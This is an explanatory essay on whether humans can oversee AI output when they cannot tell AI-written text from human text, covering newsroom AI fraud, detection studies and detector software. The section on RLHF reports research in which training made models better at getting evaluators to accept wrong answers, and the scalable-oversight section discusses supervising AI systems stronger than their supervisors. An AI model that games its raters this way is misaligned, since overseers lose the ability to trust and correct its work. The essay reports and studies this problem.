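# Human oversight when people cannot recognise AI-written text

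## What does a human overseer have to judge?

Human oversight of AI means having people check what AI systems produce, so that someone can correct or reject bad work before others rely on it. Editors do this with articles and programmers with code, and AI companies pay people to grade a model's answers during training. Most of these checks depend on a person being able to judge the work by looking at it. But language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write prose that ordinary readers often cannot tell from a person's. Only some forms of oversight require people to tell AI writing from human writing.

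On June 19, 2026 the news section of the journal *Science* ran a story about how the heartbeat affects the way the brain processes information. The byline was that of Caroline Williams, an established British freelance journalist, who had not written it. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, pieced the affair together from public posts: someone had posed as Williams, sold the story to *Science* by email and collected the fee. *Science* removed the story on September 16. A later analysis with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, pointed to heavy use of AI in the pitch and the first draft, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*. Yet its author, Tom Zeller Jr., who runs the science magazine *Undark*, calls the published story accurate. (Not spotless, though: Cutts notes that two of the quotes came from other writers' articles.)

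The editor who took that pitch had to make two judgements about the text. The authorship judgement was whether a machine wrote it, and the answer was probably yes, at least for the draft. The correctness judgement was whether it was true and sound, and the answer was mostly yes. The story failed because of a third matter, who would take responsibility if something in it turned out to be wrong. The editors and the scientists in the story had dealt with the writer only by email, and there was no real person behind the name.

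The fraud came to light through the real Williams, whom other editors had warned, rather than through reading. Much the same happened at the Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news outlet that ran an AI-written opinion column in April 2026. Its opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, wrote that the column "didn't seem out of the ordinary". He grew suspicious when the author sent an invoice under a different name, and only then found that the author's social media links were dead and the headshot was AI-generated.

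### Three questions that come apart

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of such incidents in the trade outlet *Press Gazette*, and several entries raise only one of the three questions. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* added a note to the top of a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, who had used AI to condense a longer draft. The note cites the newspaper's rule against using AI in the writing process but no factual error, so the case concerns only authorship.

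In the spring, a *New York Times* reporter's article quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre attacking "turncoats" in parliament. Poilievre had never said it. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. Even an editor who knew that a human journalist wrote the article could not have told from that whether the quote was real. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the technology site Ars Technica issued a retraction over fabricated quotes and fired a senior reporter.

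The hedge fund manager Stanley Druckenmiller wrote an opinion piece for the *Wall Street Journal* with AI and saw nothing to apologise for. "My name is on the piece," he said. The paper's opinion editor agreed, saying that what mattered was whether the argument was really the author's and whether the author had the standing to make it. Both men were concerned with who was responsible for the piece and considered it irrelevant who chose the words.

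What an overseer has to judge depends on the form of oversight. To enforce a ban on AI essays, an overseer has to judge whether a person or an AI wrote them. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the *New York Times* told contributors not to use generative AI "to create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing. In November readers ran an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert through Pangram, which estimated that over 70% of it was AI-written. Alpert denies using AI for it. Fact-checking the essay cannot settle the dispute, because the rule concerns how the text was produced. *Undark* makes freelancers tick a box to confirm that they have read its ban on AI text, but *Columbia Journalism Review* reports Zeller's view that the box hasn't mattered.

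An editor's sign-off makes someone responsible for a text, but it works only if that person has reviewed it. In September the American news site Cleveland.com put a reporter's name on a story that she had neither written nor reviewed, while she was on her honeymoon. The site called it an error and changed the byline. Such a byline gives readers someone to blame, but it doesn't mean that person checked the story. Even a conscientious sign-off is only as good as the signer's ability to judge the work, so taking responsibility for a text still requires judging whether it is correct.

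The ratings that AI companies use to train their models depend on correctness. Knowing what a language model does when it writes helps explain how.

### How a language model writes, and how ratings shape it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted towards the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris", but many tokens are plausible after "The weather today was", which is one reason the same request can produce different answers.

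The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over a huge amount of text, much of it written by people, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Training therefore pushes the model toward text that resembles human prose. Any giveaway in the wording is a remaining flaw in the imitation or a habit from later training, and nothing in the method requires one to exist. But a likely sentence can still be false. The Poilievre quotation about turncoats was the sort of thing an opposition leader might say, and it got into print in 2026 even though current systems can search the web and run code to check themselves.

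A model trained only to predict text may not answer well, so developers train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. People rate a collection of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, which can grade far more answers than people could.

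This process involves three different measures of a good answer: whether it is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how it scores with a reward model that imitates that person. Training optimises the third. If people tend to approve of long or confident answers, the reward model learns the same preference, and the language model can raise its score by giving longer and more confident answers that are no more correct.

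Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They gave 35 evaluators a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. With a reward model built for this task, RLHF raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before and 65.1% after. The pattern was the same in programming, where approval rose by 14.3 points and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

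These models were small even for 2024, and three minutes is not long for a passage of that length, so the numbers apply only to that set-up. More importantly, the failure had nothing to do with authorship. The evaluators' task was to grade a model's output, so a perfect AI detector would not have helped them.

### What scalable oversight is for

If human ratings steer training, and training can exploit the raters' mistakes, then better models will need better judging. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described a harder problem, supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. A company could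 make up for a shortage of raters' time by hiring more of them, but that would not obviously solve the second problem, where the raters may lack the ability to judge the work.

Researchers therefore look for ways a weaker supervisor can correctly judge the work of a stronger AI. One proposal is to have two AIs argue against each other in front of a judge, and another is to have a model criticise its own answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) states the aim as accurate training feedback on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that a weaker system that judges a stronger one accurately can also improve it, because the verdicts can be used as feedback.

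*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that where these methods use AIs as overseers, nobody has verified that those AIs are themselves aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their developers intend. Scalable oversight is concerned with whether the work is correct, and everybody knows from the start that an AI did it.

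### Why failing at one does not mean failing at the other

A reader who cannot tell who wrote a text may still be able to tell whether it is right. Someone who has only the text must judge authorship from the wording, but correctness can often be checked against evidence outside the text. An editor can listen to a recording of Poilievre's speech, and a programmer can run the code. These checks work equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

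Many experiments ask people to sort texts into "real" and "fake", which blurs the difference between who wrote a text and whether it is accurate. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, point out that a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, though a real-or-fake task treats it as such. Studies that ask the two questions separately find a gap between the scores. In an early one, *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people tweets written by Twitter users or by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Respondents scored 50% when judging who wrote the tweets, no better than chance. When judging accuracy, they were right on 78% of the true tweets and 91% of the false ones.

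Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, found a similar gap between recognising a text's origin and judging its truth in 2,438 judgements of news fragments, again with AI text from models that are now old. For true AI-written items, participants judged the origin correctly 44.6% of the time and the truth 65.8% of the time. For false AI-written items, the figures were 58.6% and 75.1%.

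This is decent evidence that people can judge whether a text is true without being able to tell whether AI wrote it, and weaker evidence that they judge truth well. The tweets covered subjects such as the flat Earth and vaccines and autism, where many adults already know the answer. The evaluators with the 5,000-token passage didn't have that advantage. Fatigue may also make people less accurate. In *Interrupting the Chain*, participants spotted 71.2% of fake items among their first ten responses and 60.9% in responses 21 to 30, while their score on origin stayed near 56%. The researchers treat that trend as exploratory, but it seems plausible.

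Failing to recognise AI-written text also makes overseers worse at judging correctness in one situation, when they use authorship as a shortcut, as some do. For example, because AI drafts often contain invented quotes, an editor might reject whatever looks AI-written and check the rest lightly. Once the editor can no longer tell which drafts are AI-written, the drafts with invented quotes get only the light check.

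### What a flag is worth

When readers are only slightly better than guessing, the effectiveness of a ban on AI text depends on two rates. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that readers correctly flag. The false positive rate is the share of human texts they wrongly flag. (Wen and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts.) Chance accuracy is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% when the two answers are equally common.

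Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, found that readers were right about 59% of the time on an even mix of human and AI texts. An editor's submissions may not be evenly split. Suppose 200 of 1,000 submissions are AI-written and the reader is right 59% of the time on both kinds. The true positive rate is then 59% and the false positive rate is 41%.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
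|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 118 | 82 | 200 |
| Human-written | 328 | 472 | 800 |
| Total | 446 | 554 | 1,000 |

Of the 446 flags, 118 are right, or about 26%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result without the table:

P(AI | flag) = P(flag | AI) × P(AI) / (P(flag | AI) × P(AI) + P(flag | human) × P(human))

= 0.59 × 0.20 / (0.59 × 0.20 + 0.41 × 0.80) = 0.118 / 0.446 ≈ 0.26

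Before anyone reads a submission, the chance that it is AI-written is 20%. A flag raises that chance to 26%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 15%. Out of 1,000 submissions, an editor who rejected every flagged text would turn away 328 written by people and 118 written by AI, and would let through the other 82 written by AI.

How often a flag is correct depends on the mix of texts as much as on the reader's skill. If 500 of the thousand texts were AI-written, 59% of the same reader's flags would be correct. If 200 were, the reader would have to judge both AI and human texts correctly 80% of the time for half the flags to be correct. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because someone who calls every submission human would be 80% accurate on that second mix while catching none of the AI texts.

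Assuming equal accuracy on AI and human texts is a simplification, since Kalashnikova and colleagues found a slight tendency to answer "human". If the reader correctly identified 54% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, 27% of the texts they flagged would be AI-written, almost the same as with equal accuracy.

The same calculation gives better results for judging correctness. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false, a reader as accurate as those Spitale and colleagues tested on tweets would flag 182 of the false claims and 176 of the true ones. About half the flags would be right, and only 18 false claims would get through. Readers would do worse on harder material.

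## Can people still tell AI output from human work?

The 59% accuracy figure is an average over many people and many kinds of text. Kalashnikova and colleagues collected 9,164 judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres and kept 7,943 after quality checks. People found structured, factual formats easier to judge than more complex genres, and some models' output easier to spot than others'. In other experiments, readers' accuracy has ranged from chance to almost perfect. Much of that variation depends on who the readers were and what the researchers asked them to do.

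### Experiments in which readers mostly guess

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 people, who rated each fragment on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". AI and human text got nearly the same average score, with a gap (0.04 standard deviations) no bigger than chance would produce. The AI text came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three small open models, Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral. All six models are now old (the newest dates from 2024), yet people could not pick out text from even the small ones. But about 98% of the fragments in the pool were machine-made, so the study is a good test of whether any of the six models stood out (none did) but a weaker test of how readers judge human writing.

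The August 2026 follow-up, *Interrupting the Chain*, used nearly the same models. Its participants recognised false AI items as machine-made more often than true ones, so perhaps some of them took falsehood as a sign of a machine. Haste went with worse results. Loth and colleagues found that 47.8% of the origin judgements made within 34 seconds were correct, against 56.4% of the slower ones. (The paper also gives an overall figure of 58.4% for AI content, nearly the same as its figure for false items alone. That could only be right if almost every AI item were false, so the breakdowns are probably the safer guide.)

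Results are similar for personal profiles and poems. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of how Amazon reviewers voice suspicions about authorship, cites earlier work in which people were 50–52% accurate on AI-written self-descriptions, across six experiments with 4,600 people, and 46.6% accurate on poetry. Readers also rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

Professional experience mostly doesn't help people recognise AI-written text in their own field. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 covering text, images and voice. Seventeen people who read applications for a medical school correctly identified the authorship of personal statements 56% of the time. Twenty experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons, given full-length manuscripts from their own specialty, were right 54% of the time. Sixty-three university lecturers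 recognised 57% of the AI excerpts and 64% of the human ones in a test modelled on German theses, and 45 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from an expert's. In a small pilot, professional coaches often could not tell whether a half-marathon training plan was written by AI.

Seventeen of the 30 studies in Ramos's review reported no good evidence that people beat chance, and six reported good evidence that they do. When Ramos recalculated the margins of error, only 8 of 34 accuracy estimates were clearly above 50%. That probably overstates the failure, because the recalculation uses the number of raters as the sample size and ignores how many items each rater judged. A group of 20 who got 70% right would not count as better than guessing. Two raters for a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but a sample of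 two can never pass such a test. The review also covers only one database, and Ramos screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results.

### Readers who are almost never wrong

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines. For each article, the readers gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a paragraph of reasons. Four of the first five readers either did not use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four labelled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to chance. The fifth reader, who edited AI text every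 day, was nearly perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with a background similar to the fifth reader's, who did about as well.

These five experts went on to read 300 articles in five batches, most of which were harder than the first. In one batch, the AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which most of the experts had never used. In another, a model had paraphrased the AI articles to disguise them. The next batch used o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model released during the study. For the last batch, the researchers asked the experts what giveaways they looked for and instructed o1-pro to avoid them. The experts' majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles, although nobody had trained them or told them which of their answers were right.

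The experts were less reliable individually. One caught 17% of the plain o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones, because they took contractions and slang as signs of human writing. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. On average across all five batches, a single expert caught 87% of the AI articles and flagged 6% of the human ones. For the editor with 200 AI texts among 1,000 submissions, about 80% of the expert's flags would be right, compared with 26% for the average reader. A panel of five would do better still but cost more, since Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article.

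A larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 19 annotators judged nearly 8,800 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages, with an average accuracy of 87.6%. The researchers wanted to find out how good people can get, so they deliberately left out ordinary readers. All 19 annotators were native speakers with a background in natural language processing, from final-year undergraduates to postdocs. Most of the time, they saw a human text and an AI text side by side and had to pick the human one.

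Accuracy varied widely between datasets. The annotators were almost always right on Chinese question-and-answer posts and scored 97% on Chinese student essays. They scored 80% on Russian academic summaries, but on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles (50.7%) and Arabic dialect tweets (50.1%) even a specialist did little better than chance. Many of these scores come from a single annotator, so Wang and colleagues cannot separate the difficulty of a dataset from the skill of its annotator.

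Together, the two studies are strong evidence that some people can recognise AI text reliably. It is much less clear how many people can, because the studies included only five freelancers and 19 researchers.

### What practice and feedback achieve

The experts had learned through long exposure, and brief training helps less. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, training raised untrained readers' accuracy on GPT-3 text only to about 55%. Practice without correction barely helps. Kalashnikova and colleagues measured a gain of 0.1 to 0.2% as participants worked through the texts.

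People learn to recognise AI text better with immediate feedback than with delayed feedback. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages about 100 words long. Both passages continued the same original text, but one was by its author and the other by GPT-4o. Each person judged 17 pairs. Those who learned after each answer whether they were right averaged 65.1% accuracy, against 55.4% for those who found out only at the end. The immediate-feedback group's accuracy rose during the session, although nobody told them what to look for.

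The effect on how well confidence tracked accuracy may matter more. Both groups were about equally confident, but people without feedback did worst when they were most certain, scoring below 50% at the top of the seven-point confidence scale. With feedback, the most confident answers were the most accurate. Teachers and editors are most likely to accuse someone when they feel certain, and they usually work without feedback. An editor who rejects a suspicious submission rarely learns whether AI wrote it.

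Training can help with images too. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* describes an experiment in which 32 analysts working for the US government made 2,544 judgements. Half an hour of training raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, as the analysts correctly recognised real images 14.2 points more often. Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, reports that teaching people which visual cues to look for nearly doubled their accuracy on AI-generated faces.

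### Why the results differ

Experience explains a good deal of how well people recognise AI text, but only some kinds of experience help. The experts that Russell and colleagues hired used language models for writing and editing, while people who used them for other things did no better than non-users. In the Czech experiment, how often people used AI did not predict their accuracy. Someone who edits AI drafts for a living reads many texts knowing that a machine wrote them, which is close to the feedback that Milička and colleagues provided. People's assessments of their own ability are not much use for predicting accuracy. Self-reported familiarity with fake news was associated with better judgements of whether a human or a machine wrote a text in the first study by Loth and colleagues, but the link with accuracy almost disappeared in the follow-up.

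Genre and length also matter. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores on tweets to their short length, and those on Wikipedia text to language models training on it so heavily that they imitate it well. Their annotators found news, student essays and peer reviews much easier to judge. Length alone is not enough for readers without the relevant experience, since the surgeons had about 2,500 words per manuscript and still scored 54%.

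Telling AI text from human text is easier when the two are side by side than when judging one text alone. In Arabic and Russian, the annotators scored over 20 points lower on single texts than on paired news articles, though the genres also differed, so the gap can't all be attributed to the format. In most real oversight, an editor has one submission and no human version to compare it with. But the format does not explain the expert results. The freelancers judged one article at a time, and the Czech readers saw pairs and still scored only 55.4% without feedback.

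Text from a better model is sometimes easier to detect. In Italian news, the same annotator was right 88% of the time against Anita, a small model adapted to Italian, and 100% of the time against GPT-4o. With Arabic tweets, however, GPT-4o was harder to detect than a smaller model. Prompts can also make AI text more like human writing. When Wang and colleagues used prompts that explained how the models' writing differed from a person's, the new versions closed the gap at least partly in over half of the cases.

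Writers also respond to scrutiny. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), researchers warned some writers but not others about AI detection, then asked judges which of two texts was the human one. Across 1,999 pairs, the judges chose the warned writer's text 54.13% of the time, a small effect that makes oversight harder.

Whether readers suspect AI probably matters more. Ramos reports a small experiment in which 21 women conversed with either a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI identified it with about 85% accuracy, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. In nearly every study of text, researchers tell participants to look for AI. The opinion editor at the Mississippi Free Press was not looking for it when the fake column arrived, so laboratory scores may overstate how well people detect AI text at work.

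### Which cues help and which mislead

The untrained readers that Russell and colleagues hired treated any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also thought that people write more grammatically than machines, when people actually make more mistakes. The Czech readers tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. They also expected AI prose to be static and heavy with nouns, so they did well when it fitted that stereotype and badly when it didn't. Feedback weakened both of the Czech readers' assumptions.

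Experts look for more specific signs. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, usually particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including the "not only ... but also" construction and a habit of listing exactly three items. They mentioned quotations in about a fifth, because every source in an AI article tends to speak in the same formal voice. One expert noticed that AI articles often use the names Emily and Sarah, which would be hard to guess without having read a lot of AI prose. At least one of the two names appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles.

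Wang and colleagues found broader differences across the nine languages they studied. Human texts contained more exact figures, names, places and dates, and varied more in length, structure and mood. AI texts in languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Japanese lacked regional, cultural and religious nuance. However, editors take a risk if they treat concrete detail as a sign of human writing, because a model can invent it, as with the false Poilievre quotation, which was specific enough to print.

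Even good cues produce false accusations. When the experts wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had written "delve" or "crucial". Word lists also go out of date. The expert who flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch relied heavily on AI vocabulary and had no experience of Claude, which overuses different words. Anyone can also paste a list of known giveaways into a prompt, telling the model to avoid them. When the researchers did this, correct explanations mentioned vocabulary less often (42%, down from 57%), and most of the experts turned to other signs.

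### Images and video

The trend over time is clearer for images. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that US adults identify images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025.

Individual image studies vary more, partly because researchers choose different kinds of pictures. A Northwestern University team found in 2025 that people were right about roughly five images in six, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes*, and one of the researchers called many of the fakes obvious. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers from over 12,500 players of an online Microsoft quiz and found that 62% were right. Pavão (2025),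 in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose 120 difficult images, and 165 users averaged 54%, improving little with repetition.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of video clips in which one person speaks to a camera, at a podium or in an interview. An estimated 118 people, mostly students, watched five-second clips without sound, half of which were real. They caught 52.6% of the fakes made by seven recent video generators. They caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, which were made mostly by altering or animating faces.

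Viewers recognised 52.6% of the fake videos and 76.0% of the real ones, so they called 24.0% of the real videos fake. If they had seen no difference, they would have called both kinds fake equally often. The paper's description of 52.6% as barely above chance is therefore misleading. On an even mix of real and fake videos, these viewers would be right about 64% of the time.

The results for individual generators are more worrying. Viewers caught about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, but only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3, a model anyone can download, built from the first frame of a real video. Shykula and colleagues explain in their supplement that viewers called real videos fake almost exactly as often, so these clips seem to be indistinguishable from real footage, at least for five seconds with the sound off.

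### What "at chance" does and does not establish

The video result shows why a single percentage can mislead. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate is a better measure of how well people tell AI output from human work. This difference is zero for someone who guesses, however suspicious or trusting they are, and 100 points for someone who is never wrong. On an even mix of AI and human items, accuracy is 50% plus half of this difference.

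| Who judged what | AI work flagged | Human work flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained readers, articles (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | 52% | 5 points |
| Lecturers, academic excerpts (Ramos) | 57% | 36% | 21 points |
| Viewers, all fake clips (Shykula and colleagues) | 53% | 24% | 29 points |
| Viewers, LTX 2.3 clips built from a real frame (Shykula and colleagues) | 25% | 24% | 1 point |
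| A single expert, articles (Russell and colleagues) | 87% | 6% | 81 points |

The lecturers and the untrained readers caught the same share of AI texts, but the lecturers wrongly accused far fewer people. Epoch AI reports that people identified 54% of recent AI images, but whether that amounts to guessing depends on how often the same people call real photographs fake. Ramos lists a study in which language instructors had a 28% chance of recognising a machine translation. That figure could be low because they answered "human" most of the time, so it doesn't show that they did worse than guessing.

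When the difference really is close to zero, it shows that these people got no useful information about authorship from what they saw, on this material and under these conditions. The information may still be there. The LTX 2.3 clips were among the easier ones for automated detectors, so they contain traces that people can't see. Other people might also succeed where these raters failed, since the untrained readers and the experts in the table started on the same 60 articles. A null result from eight or twenty raters can also miss a modest ability.

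These scores may not apply to today's systems, because most of the text models that the studies name date from 2024 or earlier. The fall in image scores gives little reason to expect untrained readers to do better against newer models. It is unclear whether experts would remain accurate. Their majority vote stayed accurate against o1-pro, but their average confidence dropped to 4.21 out of 5, from 4.48 in the previous batch, and they gave the lowest confidence rating to 15% of their verdicts on the disguised articles. An organisation that relies on expert readers would need to keep testing them on texts of known origin from current models.

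## Can detection software do what readers cannot?

Panels of expert readers are very accurate, but few organisations could afford to have one check everything. Software is cheaper, and the best programs now wrongly flag far fewer human texts than a single expert does. That holds for texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, but the software is much less useful when both worked on a text.

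### How a trained detector works

To build a detector, developers collect a large set of texts of known origin, label each one as human or AI, and train a model to predict the label. Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way to tell*, compares this to spam filtering. The detector gives each new text a score, often between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the text more closely resembles the AI examples. Someone must choose a threshold and treat every text that scores above it as AI-written. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more AI texts through.

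*Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how the company behind the Pangram detector makes its training data. The company takes texts known to be human-written and has a language model write a new text on the same topic as each one, so the detector can't succeed by learning that certain topics are more common in AI text. It also has models edit parts of the human texts, which gives the detector examples of mixed work.

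A detector trained like this can lose accuracy on text unlike its examples, such as the output of a new model. Watermarking avoids that problem. The AI company places a hidden statistical pattern in its model's output, and anyone with the right key can check for it without judging the style. But watermarking requires the company's cooperation, while a trained detector needs only the text.

### Fixing the rate of false accusations in advance

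*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and reviews. Four language models from 2025 each wrote a matching set of the same size. Three detectors were commercial (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI). The fourth was RoBERTa, a free detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

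A score of 0.5 means different things on different detectors, so comparing them all at that threshold isn't quite fair. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a policy cap. An organisation first decides what false positive rate it can tolerate, then sets each detector's threshold to stay within that limit, and then compares how much AI text each one misses.

| Detector | Human texts flagged, threshold 0.5 | AI texts missed, threshold 0.5 | AI texts missed, 0.5% policy cap |
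|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.35% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.8–23.0% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | 99.7–99.9% |

(The ranges cover the four models that wrote the AI texts.)

Pangram missed less under the cap because it had flagged no human texts at a threshold of 0.5, so its threshold could be lowered. GPTZero missed 100% because its false positive rate stayed at 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and it could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing. The human texts it got wrong must have scored about as high as AI texts. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed at most 2.9%.

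These results are good, but they somewhat overstate how well the detectors work. The researchers set the capped thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, and the AI texts came from plain prompts. A detector that made no errors on the 1,992 human texts could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.15% on such texts. Very short texts were harder, and Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of human restaurant reviews under 50 words.

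### How much a software flag is worth

Suppose the editor with 200 AI texts among 1,000 submissions uses a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of human texts and misses 0.35% of AI texts. It would flag 199 AI texts and 4 human ones, so 98% of its flags would be right, compared with 26% for the average reader and about 80% for a single expert.

Most of that improvement comes from the low false positive rate. If a detector caught only half the AI texts but had the same 0.5% rate, about 96% of its flags would still be correct. But if only 10 of the 1,000 submissions were AI-written, the first detector would flag those 10 and 5 human texts, so a third of the people accused would be innocent.

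Testing the same person repeatedly also raises the chance of a false flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT, but higher rates per applicant, because each applicant submits several essays. If a student hands in 20 essays and each has a 0.5% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. This assumes the errors are independent, which they may not be, since someone who writes one essay that resembles AI prose will probably write others that do.

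Requiring a second detector to agree can reduce false positives. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5% of human texts, and their errors are independent, they will both flag only 0.25%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an open version of Pangram and another open detector, Binoculars, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. An organisation that acts only when both agree will miss more AI text, but the loss is limited because the two detectors tended to catch the same AI pages.

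### Tests on the systems of 2026

The newest large test, in *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026), used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model working only from a written prompt, also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, so the test is not fully independent. In a smaller test, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and every text from a set of newer models.

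Public datasets may have ended up in the models' training data, so Desai and colleagues also tested the detectors on 200 stories newer than the detectors' training data. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 recent news articles, the general-purpose models agreed with Pangram 93–98% of the time, but nobody knows for certain who wrote them, so this measures only agreement.

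Agreement was lower in an earlier study of published journalism, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 it had labelled as human. When GPTZero's "mixed" label is counted as AI, the detectors disagreed about 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled as AI and GPTZero as human. The study used an older version of Pangram, but at least one detector was wrong about each of the 118.

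General-purpose models have only recently become good at detecting AI-written text. In May 2026, the literary magazine *Granta* was widely mocked for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was only a few months early. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55% when judging who wrote the prose, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94%. General-purpose models can also be cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

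They also give reasons, which Pangram does not, but those reasons can be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before the first language models. When it used this argument on human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%.

### Is there a limit on any possible detector?

Some researchers expected detection to have failed by now. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit that applies to every detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. An AI text and a human text may have different probabilities of belonging to a given set of texts, such as all those containing the word "delve". TV is the largest such difference across all possible sets. It is 0 if people and AI produce any given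 text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate minus its false positive rate can never exceed TV. The limit on AUROC, a common measure of a detector's performance across all thresholds, follows from this. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. It is also the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and because that curve can never be more than TV above the diagonal, or above 1, the area has a maximum:

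AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

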